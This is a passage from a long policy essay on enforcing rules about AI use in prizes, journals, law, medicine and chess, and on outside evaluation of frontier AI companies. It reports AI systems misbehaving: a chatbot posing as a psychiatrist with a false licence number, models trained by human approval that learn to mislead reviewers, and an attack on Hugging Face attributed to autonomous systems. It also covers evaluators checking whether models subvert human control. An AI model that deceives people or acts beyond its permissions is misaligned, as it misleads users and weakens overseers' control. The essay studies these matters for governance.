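| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 351 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 70 | 77 | 52% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 0.8 | 1% |

The share of work written by AI may be much higher than 5%. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56% of the applicants that Isley and colleagues studied submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although the programme prohibited AI. If half of the 7,800 stories came from AI, about one in 90 flagged writers would be innocent even at a 1% false positive rate.

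The false positive rate matters more to the organisers because they can choose a better detector but not their entrants. At the 0.06% per essay that the admissions data suggest, they would wrongly flag four or five writers. The detector in the example also misses 39 of the 390 AI stories, so a story it doesn't flag may still be AI-written.

### Drafts, metadata and interviews

Provenance evidence can show how a text developed, which detectors cannot. Drafts may show a character changing sex in the third version or a scene moving from the end to the beginning. File metadata gives dates and editing times, and the version history of an online document can show whether 2,000 words were added in one minute or over six weeks.

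None of these records shows where the words came from. Someone who retypes an AI-generated story creates a record of hours of typing, and with patience could also fake some of the revisions. Programs that can write a story can probably also write rough drafts of it. A writer who cannot explain her own plot in an interview looks suspicious, but someone who spent a month rewriting a generated draft would know the plot well.

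Messages and drafts that other people received before any accusation, like those in the Caine review, are much harder to fake. Missing drafts prove little, because many honest writers overwrite a single file. A prize that treats missing drafts as suspicious should tell entrants in advance to save their versions. A signed promise is even weaker evidence. The Society of Authors lets members register books as "Human Authored", but the blogger jetse (2026) points out in *AI Detection, Part 2* that the scheme depends on their honesty.

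A detector's score may suggest cheating while the writer's drafts suggest honest work. Suppose that nine honest writers in ten can produce convincing drafts, and one cheat in ten can fake them. Among the 425 writers flagged at a 1% false positive rate, about 67 innocent people and 35 cheats would have convincing drafts, so the drafts should tip the decision in the writer's favour. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, about 35 cheats and fewer than one innocent person would have them, so the drafts should not end the inquiry unless convincing fakes are extremely rare, perhaps one cheat in a thousand. I know of no test that measures how often people can fake drafts, so juries have to estimate the most important number in this comparison.

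### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. In a simple design, a secret key divides the possible words into two halves, differently at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours one half. Human prose uses the favoured words about 50% of the time. In 300 words the standard error is √(0.25 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points, so a text with 65% favoured words is more than five standard errors above chance, which would happen in about one in ten million human-written texts.

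Checking for a watermark is close to the method FIDE uses on chess moves, and anyone with the key can calculate its false positive rate. However, a watermark helps only if the AI company adds one and lets others check for it. People can run openly available models without it, and heavy rewriting or translation weakens the pattern, so the absence of a watermark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. A watermark does show that a program produced much of the wording, but the program may only have polished a human draft, which some rules allow.

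### Which uses the evidence supports

Detectors are good enough for initial screening of long English prose if organisers choose one with a low false positive rate in independent tests and tell entrants they are using it. Organisers should treat a flag as a reason to look at the writer's drafts. Pangram itself recommends using a high score to start a conversation with writers about how they worked. In Isley's study, admissions staff were much worse than the software at identifying AI text, although Fortune (2025) reports that frequent chatbot users do better. Organisers who relied on readers' instincts would probably accuse more innocent people than those who used a good detector.

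A detector's score can also be strong supporting evidence, especially if the same detector does not flag the writer's older work or comparable stories by other people, as in Vara's check. A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because both may react to the same features of style.

The evidence does not support taking away a prize or a licence on a detector's score alone. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the odds that a flagged writer in the example had used AI would be nearly 500 to one, enough to meet most disciplinary standards. But nobody can be sure that the rate applies to her, because her genre or variety of English may be rare in the tests, and the company may have changed the detector since. No prose detector has a figure for an individual writer as well founded as FIDE's threshold for online chess. Even a correct flag may only mean that she had a chatbot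 tidy her sentences.

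## What the cases share and where they differ

In four of the eight cases, someone has received a penalty for breaking a rule on AI. The other four have produced few penalties or none.

| Case | Kind of rule | What a breach leaves behind | Who looks for it | Penalty | Anyone punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, music and game awards | Human authorship (Oscars, Grammys); prohibition (Indie Game Awards) | Little in the finished work | Journalists and fans, sometimes organisers | Ineligibility, loss of the prize | Yes, one studio |
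| Short-story prizes | Originality in 2026; human authorship at Caine for 2027 | Style, and whatever drafts the writer kept | Readers and journalists | Loss of the prize | No, organisers cleared the accused |
| Millennium Prizes | None on AI | Nothing, since there is no rule to break | Nobody | None | No |
| Academic journals | Disclosure | Almost nothing | Editors, rarely | Correction, possible misconduct finding | Few known cases |
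| Machine-learning conferences | Prohibition for some ICML reviewers | Phrases the organisers planted | Organisers, in every review | Rejection of the reviewer's own papers | Yes, hundreds |
| Lawyers | Responsibility | Citations of cases that do not exist | Opponents and judges | Fines, suspension | Yes, often |
| Doctors | Responsibility | A chart like any other | Boards, after a complaint | Up to loss of the licence | No known case |
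| Chess | Prohibition (FIDE); engines allowed (ICCF) | Unusually good moves, sometimes a phone | Arbiters, opponents, statisticians | Bans, loss of title | Yes |

### Evidence in the work

The easiest rules to enforce seem to be those where a violation leaves evidence that an outsider can check. Invented court cases and the phrases ICML planted are the clearest examples. When an author hides AI polishing or a doctor approves a program's advice without thinking, the resulting page looks like any other.

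Chess fits this explanation worst. FIDE has enforced its ban for longer than most of the other bodies have had a rule, yet its best-known convictions rested on phones, confessions and a refused scan. A grandmaster who took three hints a game could play for months before statistical analysis caught him. FIDE can enforce its ban without evidence in the moves because its arbiters are in the hall during the game. A prize jury or a journal sees only the finished text, so it depends on records kept by others, such as the poet's messages in the Caine review.

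A trace is also useless if nobody looks for it. Players noticed suspicious textures in *Clair Obscur* when it came out, but the organisers acted only after the studio confirmed the players' suspicions. Reviewers at NeurIPS, who gained nothing by checking bibliographies, missed fabricated references in dozens of papers. By contrast, the city of Cleveland had a reason to look for Arleesha Wilson's missing cases because it was trying to win a lawsuit, and Kirill Shevchenko's opponents had a reason to watch him because they could lose their games. This incentive may explain much of the difference between lawyers, who have opponents, and doctors, who do not.

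### Power over the person

Controlling something people need may help a body enforce its AI rules, but it doesn't explain every case. It fits lawyers, who need licences, chess professionals, who need ratings, and machine-learning researchers, who need conferences to accept their papers. It fits medical boards worst, because they can end a doctor's career but there is no known case of one disciplining a doctor over AI. Academics need publications too, yet hardly any of them follow journals' disclosure rules. The Indie Game Awards controlled only its own prizes, yet it acted within days.

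Bodies with more power usually have to meet a heavier burden of proof, as lawyers' disciplinary authorities do and prize juries do not. Power helps more when a body is gathering evidence. FIDE can search players because refusing is itself an offence. The Commonwealth Foundation could ask its winners for drafts, and they risked losing a prize if they refused. Vauhini Vara, the journalist who accused the Caine winner, had no such leverage over him and relied mainly on the published text. Medical boards can also investigate, but they usually wait for a complaint.

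### The chance of being caught

*Deterrence*, a review of research on crime by Nagin, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not clearly fall at 18, when adult penalties begin. But in a randomised trial, an imminent and nearly certain threat of even a short time in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. Nagin adds that the consequence must still be unpleasant, though it need not be harsh.

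Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters. In a 2025 paper for the research firm NSI, Tyler ranks likelihood first, then speed, then severity. Nagin thinks the effect of speed is ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

The journals fit this theory well, since authors who keep quiet run almost no risk and nearly all of them do. Lawyers fit it worst. Opponents and judges read their filings, and the press had covered fabricated citations since 2023, yet the number of American cases involving lawyers rose steeply in 2025.

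The likely reason is that deterrence works on choices. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) describes deterrence as a theory that people weigh the benefits of a crime against its consequences. Most lawyers who file an invented case, like Jisuh Lee, probably never chose to do so. Lying to the judge afterwards is a choice, so the threat of suspension is more likely to deter it.

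Even when lawyers know the danger, being caught does not always lead to punishment. Only about one in five of the American database entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. If opponents and judges notice half of all fake citations, a lawyer who files one has roughly a one in ten chance of a sanction and a much higher chance of appearing in a public ruling. Nagin suggests that informal consequences, including lost standing and the censure of friends, may far outweigh the official penalty and depend more on being caught than on the sentence. That seems plausible for a solo lawyer whose clients can search for her name, although Nagin's evidence comes from crimes such as theft and gun violence and may not fully apply to professionals.

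Informal penalties also fall on people who did nothing wrong. David Navara and the prizewinning story writers suffered them without any finding against them.

### How the rules spread

Many of the bodies copied one another. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) names three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations that a body depends on. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to imitate whoever looks legitimate or successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share an education and tend to approach problems in similar ways. In the article's words, these pressures end up "making organizations more similar without necessarily making them more efficient".

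In academic publishing, the rules quickly became alike, but authors went on ignoring them. Mathematicians took their statement from COPE, and computer science conferences borrowed most of their rules from the field's large societies. By October 2025, about 85% of the journals in He and Bu's survey required disclosure of AI use.

Lawyers' rules were alike from the start, because the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI interpreted duties that most states already shared.

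Scandals, by contrast, pushed the rules apart, because each body wrote its rule in response to its own embarrassment. The film academy's first clause followed the arguments over *The Brutalist*. The Caine Prize's new policy bans retouched AI drafts and also forbids the prize to scan a story without the writer's consent, which almost certainly reflects the prize's own dispute. *Granta* reacted to a very similar accusation by ending its partnership with the Commonwealth prize.

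Pressure also came from members. ICML wrote two policies because its reviewers disagreed, and the American Medical Association attacked the medical federation's report within weeks. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and the actors wanted studios to get consent before using digital copies of them. The Oscars' acting rule, which requires that humans perform a role "with their consent", resembles that demand.

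*Theorizing Change* (2024) argues that professional associations can legitimise a change by hosting the debate about it, first among members and then in how the profession presents itself to outsiders. The consultations on a shared disclosure standard for journals are a good example, although they have not yet produced agreement.

Political scientists who study how norms spread between countries describe three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few states. Once about a third have accepted the norm, the others follow much faster, largely because they want to look like respectable members of the group. Finally, people stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its first twenty countries, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

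The journals seem to have passed through the second stage in about three years. But this account assumes that the states that adopt a norm also have to follow it. A journal can adopt a disclosure rule to look respectable, while its authors, who have to follow the rule, feel none of that pressure. Widespread adoption is therefore weak evidence that people widely accept the norm. FIDE's ban is closer to the third stage, since the players themselves complain about suspected cheats, though Vladimir Kramnik's complaints went far beyond what the evidence supported.

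The cases also depart from DiMaggio and Powell's account when bodies have different aims. FIDE and the ICCF govern the same game and have seen the same engines improve, but FIDE bans engine help during play because it wants to measure how well a person plays alone, while the ICCF allows it because it has no practical way to measure that.

### Why responsibility spread and limits did not

Lawyers' associations, medical regulators, journals and arXiv all came to allow people to use AI but hold them responsible for the result. Limits on use were less common. Hardly any journals prohibited AI, and the *Science* journals soon dropped their ban on AI-generated text.

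One advantage of the responsibility rule is that professional bodies could base it largely on existing rules. The bar association's committee applied its duties of competence and candour, the medical federation applied the standard of care, and the medical editors pointed to a condition of authorship that was older than ChatGPT. A prohibition would have needed new wording, a definition of AI and a way to detect violations. It would also have put a large share of members in breach, since most doctors, for example, already use AI.

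The responsibility rule also goes out of date more slowly. A limit on what AI may do needs revising each time ordinary software gains a new function, but a lawyer is equally responsible for a brief whether a chatbot or an agent drafted it.

A less flattering explanation is that the rule requires little work from the body that adopts it. A medical board can declare doctors responsible for AI and then do nothing until somebody complains. Limits on AI use survived mainly where holding people responsible for the result would not serve the purpose, as with a chess title or a prize for fiction.

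The rule also fits poorly with the purpose of a licence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) objects that licensing systems cannot express what a credential asserts when its holder did not produce the substance of the work. It suggests, among other things, a credential that would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs, even if she had been careful. A signature would then work more like insurance than like evidence of skill. The Ninth Circuit moved slightly in this direction when it treated signing as the moment of breach, though the lawyers it was punishing had not checked at all.

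### What it costs to disclose

Lawyers who check their citations usually don't have to disclose that they used AI, while authors under a disclosure rule do. Experiments suggest that disclosure does those authors some harm.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the best-known series of experiments, which found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not remove the penalty. The finding on mandatory disclosure is bad news for journals, which might have hoped that readers would not hold a compulsory statement against an author.

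Schilke and Reimann estimated the size of the effect in a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* In it, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. The difference of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.82, so this experiment alone is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a large one. A replication found the same pattern. Many people would find it cold to use a chatbot for a dismissal letter, and the loss of trust may well be smaller for a methods section.

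Participants who saw the disclosure rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that seeing the method as unusual prompts the harsher judgements, though their design cannot establish this. If they are right, the judgements should soften as AI use becomes ordinary.

Other studies suggest that the penalty depends on the kind of writing and on how much the program did. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) collected 990 ratings from 261 people. Disclosure generally made authors seem less trustworthy and competent, especially in personal and social messages, but the effect was weaker among people who knew more about AI. Research reviewed in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) also found that employees who get help from AI are seen as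 less competent and less hireable than those who get help from a person.

Research papers may be a milder case. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. Readers speculated about who had written the text when there was no statement, and including one stopped the speculation and increased their trust. Automated reviewers seem to show a similar pattern. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers did not mark down papers that disclosed AI assistance, but that all of them marked down papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work.

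An author who did most of the work herself therefore has less to fear from a disclosure rule than the first experiments imply. Authors who relied heavily on AI have the most to lose, and readers most need disclosure from them.

According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, people lose more trust if they are exposed later than if they disclose at the start. But even if exposure lost an author three times as much trust, she would do better on average to stay silent as long as her chance of exposure was below one in three, and for a journal author it is far below that. Schilke and Reimann conclude that a disclosure mandate needs robust enforcement, because otherwise it penalizes only the honest. Journals can hardly provide that enforcement with today's detectors. Requiring a statement from everybody, which the drafters of the shared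 standard are considering, would at least reduce the trust lost by disclosing, because a disclosure would no longer single anyone out.

### Whether the rules protect the public or the members

People who write rules about AI often belong to the profession that AI might undercut, and critics of licensing have a well-documented example of how this can go wrong.

In the 1990s, dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth for substantial fees. By 2003, other businesses, including some mall kiosks, were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. By law, six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and manufacturers to stop. The letters often warned that practising dentistry without a licence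 was a crime, although the statute did not mention whitening. The whiteners left the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, found that the board had restrained trade and pointed to evidence that the service was safe.

In February 2015, the US Supreme Court sided with the FTC in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (reproduced on FindLaw). State governments are largely immune from federal competition law when they regulate as states, but the Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates shares that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. A state official must be able to review the substance of the board's decisions and veto them. The majority worried that ethical standards "may blend with private anticompetitive motives" in ways that even the people involved find hard to notice,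 though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

Justice Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, replied that practitioners had run such boards since before the federal competition statute of 1890. He thought this made sense because a dental board staffed by accountants, though less likely to favour dentists, would know little about dentistry. Alito conceded that professions had often used licensing for their own benefit, but argued that policing this was not the federal courts' job.

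Figures from medicine give critics some support. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) quotes the economists Gottlieb and Nicholson, who found that from 1980 to 2025 the US population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%. First-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%, leaving about 11% fewer places per person and 44% fewer per older person. Osteopathic schools and doctors trained abroad fill part of the gap. Even so, such slow growth makes it hard for the profession to argue that patients should wait for a doctor rather than use a program.

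American competition authorities are also targeting occupational licensing barriers again. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in December 2025 the FTC wrote a letter supporting a plan to end the American Bar Association's say over who may join the Texas bar, and that the Texas Supreme Court adopted the change in January. Neither the letter nor the decision concerned AI. Wilts (2026), in *US FTC again targeting occupation-licensing barriers, official says*, reports that an FTC official said in June that the federal government still had limited resources for such work.

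How well the charge fits depends on whom an AI rule restrains. Most of the rules in the eight cases bind the profession's own members. When ICML stops reviewers from using chatbots, or a court fines a lawyer for citing an invented case, nobody outside the profession loses business. The American Bar Association's opinion on fees even cuts the incomes of members who bill by the hour. The Oscars' rules do help screenwriters and actors, but they govern only awards, and a studio can still sell a film with a synthetic star.

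Rules that reserve a task for licence holders are more open to the charge of protecting members' incomes. California's guidance, for example, lets AI agents do legal work only under a lawyer's supervision. If checking takes ten minutes and clients still pay for a lawyer, the requirement protects lawyers' incomes, even if it also does other things. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* predicts more generally that scarce licences will keep prices high while the cost of doing the work collapses.

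Other cases involve real harm. *Curb Your AI*, by MG+M, another law firm, describes a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor of psychiatry and had more than 45,000 interactions with users. It gave a Pennsylvania investigator a false licence number and offered to assess the investigator's mental health, and the state's medical board sued to stop the platform. The board was protecting people from a false claim, which is very different from pursuing teeth-whitening kiosks.

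Cases of invented citations can be used to argue for or against requiring a professional to be in charge. Most American cases involve people without a lawyer, which is a reason for the requirement, but many of these people could not afford a lawyer. The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Public Access to Essential Professional Services* attributes part of that problem to state licensing rules, which it says discourage otherwise qualified people from becoming lawyers and doctors.

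Utah's dispute over prescription renewals superficially resembles the dental case, since eleven members of a professional board opposed a cheaper service that could replace some of their colleagues' work. But the board's letter concerned doses and side effects, not prices, and state officials could and did overrule the board, so the state kept the control that the Supreme Court found missing in North Carolina. The independent evaluation that Utah has commissioned should make the board's motives easier to judge. If it finds that the AI renews prescriptions as safely as doctors do without seeing the patient, the board will need a stronger argument against the service than the one it made in April.

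## What the cases suggest for governing advanced AI

Utah can cancel its agreement with Doctronic at any time, and Doctronic cannot renew prescriptions there without it. No professional body has comparable power over the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Some findings from the eight cases apply to these companies too, but their circumstances differ greatly from those in the cases.

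### How AI companies differ from licence holders

Professional bodies govern people who want something from them, such as a licence or a rating, and who therefore put up with investigations and searches. Anthropic and OpenAI chose and invited the outsiders who now examine their models, and negotiated the terms with them. If the talks had failed, both companies could have carried on without the examinations.

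Most breaches in the eight cases were also small. An invented citation wastes a few hours of a judge's time, and courts have been able to learn from more than 2,000 such cases. ICML could tolerate missing its more careful offenders because each of them spoiled only a few reviews. The accidents that worry AI researchers most, such as people losing control of a system, might happen only once, so catching some offenders afterwards and hoping this deters the rest is a poor way to prevent such accidents.

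When a lawyer breaks the rules, a court can suspend that lawyer. Hundreds of people contribute to an AI model, and shareholders bear most of any fine. Governments can narrow this difference by making individuals responsible. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime.

Most of the bodies also understand their members' work. FIDE can ask a grandmaster about a suspicious move, and a judge can read the cases a lawyer cites. An AI company knows far more about its unreleased models than any outsider, so anyone who wants to check its claims needs its internal records.

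### Why outsiders need access

Very few authors tell journals that they used AI, because hardly anyone can check. AI companies do publish long reports on the risks of their models, so the weakness of self-declaration appears in how those reports are worded.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The size of the speedup matters because a company whose AI helps to build the next AI may have less time to find problems in each model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public statement with the private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that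 one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would probably not have heard about that doubt if only Anthropic had seen the evidence.

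Access also determines what outsiders can test. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. A model might run without permission on the company's computers, for example, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that checking final versions could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out that attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

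### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring some in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same soon afterwards. Both companies also pledged to accept outside evaluation in a White House accord on superintelligence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

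Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. The comparison overstates their independence, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Anthropic can redact set categories of information and decides what falls into them |
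| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Redactions; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Redactions |
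| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Redactions |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for it. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one unreleased model and the raw text in which models reason before they answer, but it wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

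Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics noticed that the evaluators got less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

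The missing staff messages are a serious gap because they are a company's closest equivalent to the correspondence that helped clear the Caine Prize winner. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions may answer them well and still miss a problem that several engineers have been discussing for weeks.

FIDE can punish a player for refusing a search, but an evaluator has much weaker remedies when an AI company refuses a request. Transluce can take a refusal to OpenAI's executives and to the independent Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report publicly which requests OpenAI turned down. That gives OpenAI some reason to agree, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can overrule a refusal.

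### Conclusions without the evidence

Before the evaluators started work, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information they most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

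METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. In its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR judged the redactions justified on balance.

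The public is therefore in much the same position as it was with the Caine Prize, whose trustees announced their finding without publishing the forensic analysis. But METR, unlike the trustees, does not belong to the organisation whose conduct is in question. It could also say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

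The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to trust private "audits" of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An accountant can audit a company's books privately because accountants agree on what correct books look like. When experts disagree about how to interpret evidence, a private verdict depends heavily on which experts reviewed it. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

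Her argument is strong for safety test results, which companies could often publish at little commercial cost. It is weaker for methods of training models faster, since publishing those might speed up the race that worries her. An evaluator could publish the test results and keep the training methods private, provided that the company does not decide which information belongs in each category.

Some of the other limits are hard to justify. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise with those models. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them. Apollo may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to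 confirm something.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers often give software companies the same kind of delay. It would become a problem if a company could extend it indefinitely.

### Whether people can check work better than their own

The rules that hold lawyers and doctors responsible for their work assume that whoever signs it can catch an AI program's mistakes. An invented court case is easy to catch, but it is much harder to check a diagnosis or a long piece of code from a program that is usually right.

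In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works, and the others had only the reference works. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. Doctors with the model therefore often failed to benefit from better answers available to them.

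People also accept bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

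Code has the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's programs and its answers to reading questions. They did this before and after training the model on human approval, a common method that rewards answers people like. The training made the model more convincing but not more often correct. After it, reviewers accepted incorrect programs about 18 percentage points more often and incorrect answers to the reading questions about 24 points more often.

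Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but tended to produce worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Human review can make an accurate program's results worse. Suppose a program is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 60% of its five mistakes, which gains three cases, but also overrules 5% of its 95 correct answers, which loses nearly five. The reviewed work is right in about 93 cases. To improve the results, she would have to overrule fewer than about 3.2% of the correct answers. If the program were right in 99 of 100 cases and she still corrected 60% of its mistakes, the limit would fall to about 0.6%.

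This counts every mistake equally, although some matter more than others. A doctor who stops one fatal prescription and needlessly changes four harmless ones has done her job. Review is still worthwhile where the reviewer concentrates on the errors that matter most, but a rule that requires her to approve everything uses up her attention on cases where she will probably add nothing.

Current models comfortably outperform those used in all these experiments, so they now outperform people in more kinds of work. Tools for checking have improved too. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than paid human reviewers. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. The reviewers contributed by rejecting bad criticism, a narrower job than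 reading all the code.

Lean, the proof checker, goes furthest in this direction, since a mathematician can rely on it to check a proof she cannot follow. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved. The claim "This model will not deceive its users" cannot be stated that exactly, so a company cannot check it the same way.

A responsibility rule for AI companies should not depend on an employee having reviewed the model's work. The American Medical Association's principle, which places liability on whoever is best placed to know the risk and prevent the harm, would work better. For most model failures, that is the company that trained the model, whether or not anyone there could have spotted the particular mistake. But this works only for harms that the company can pay for. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent an accident that would bankrupt the company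 or leave nobody to bring the case.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Private bodies write rules quickly. Most leading journals had an AI policy within about two years of ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic had evaluators at desks about a month after promising to bring them in. Most of the professional bodies also answer to a court, as the case of North Carolina's dental board shows, but no court or agency oversees the evaluators' agreements in the same way. In October, Reuters found no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews.

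In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed combining the speed of private organisations with the authority of government. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license several private regulators. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of them, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that fell short. Private regulators could pay enough to hire people who understand the technology, and they could change a test in a week, which a legislature cannot do.

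England and Wales already regulate lawyers in a similar way. Under a 2007 law, the Legal Services Board oversees separate regulators for solicitors, barristers and other legal professions.

A California bill, SB 813, took up part of the idea in 2025. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulation, whereas the bill would only have given them an incentive to seek certification. The bill did not become law that year.

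The obvious objection is that regulators who depend on companies for customers would compete to be lenient, since companies will be tempted to choose the licensed regulator that asks fewer questions. Credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the firms whose debt they rate, gave high grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the objection. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.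 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

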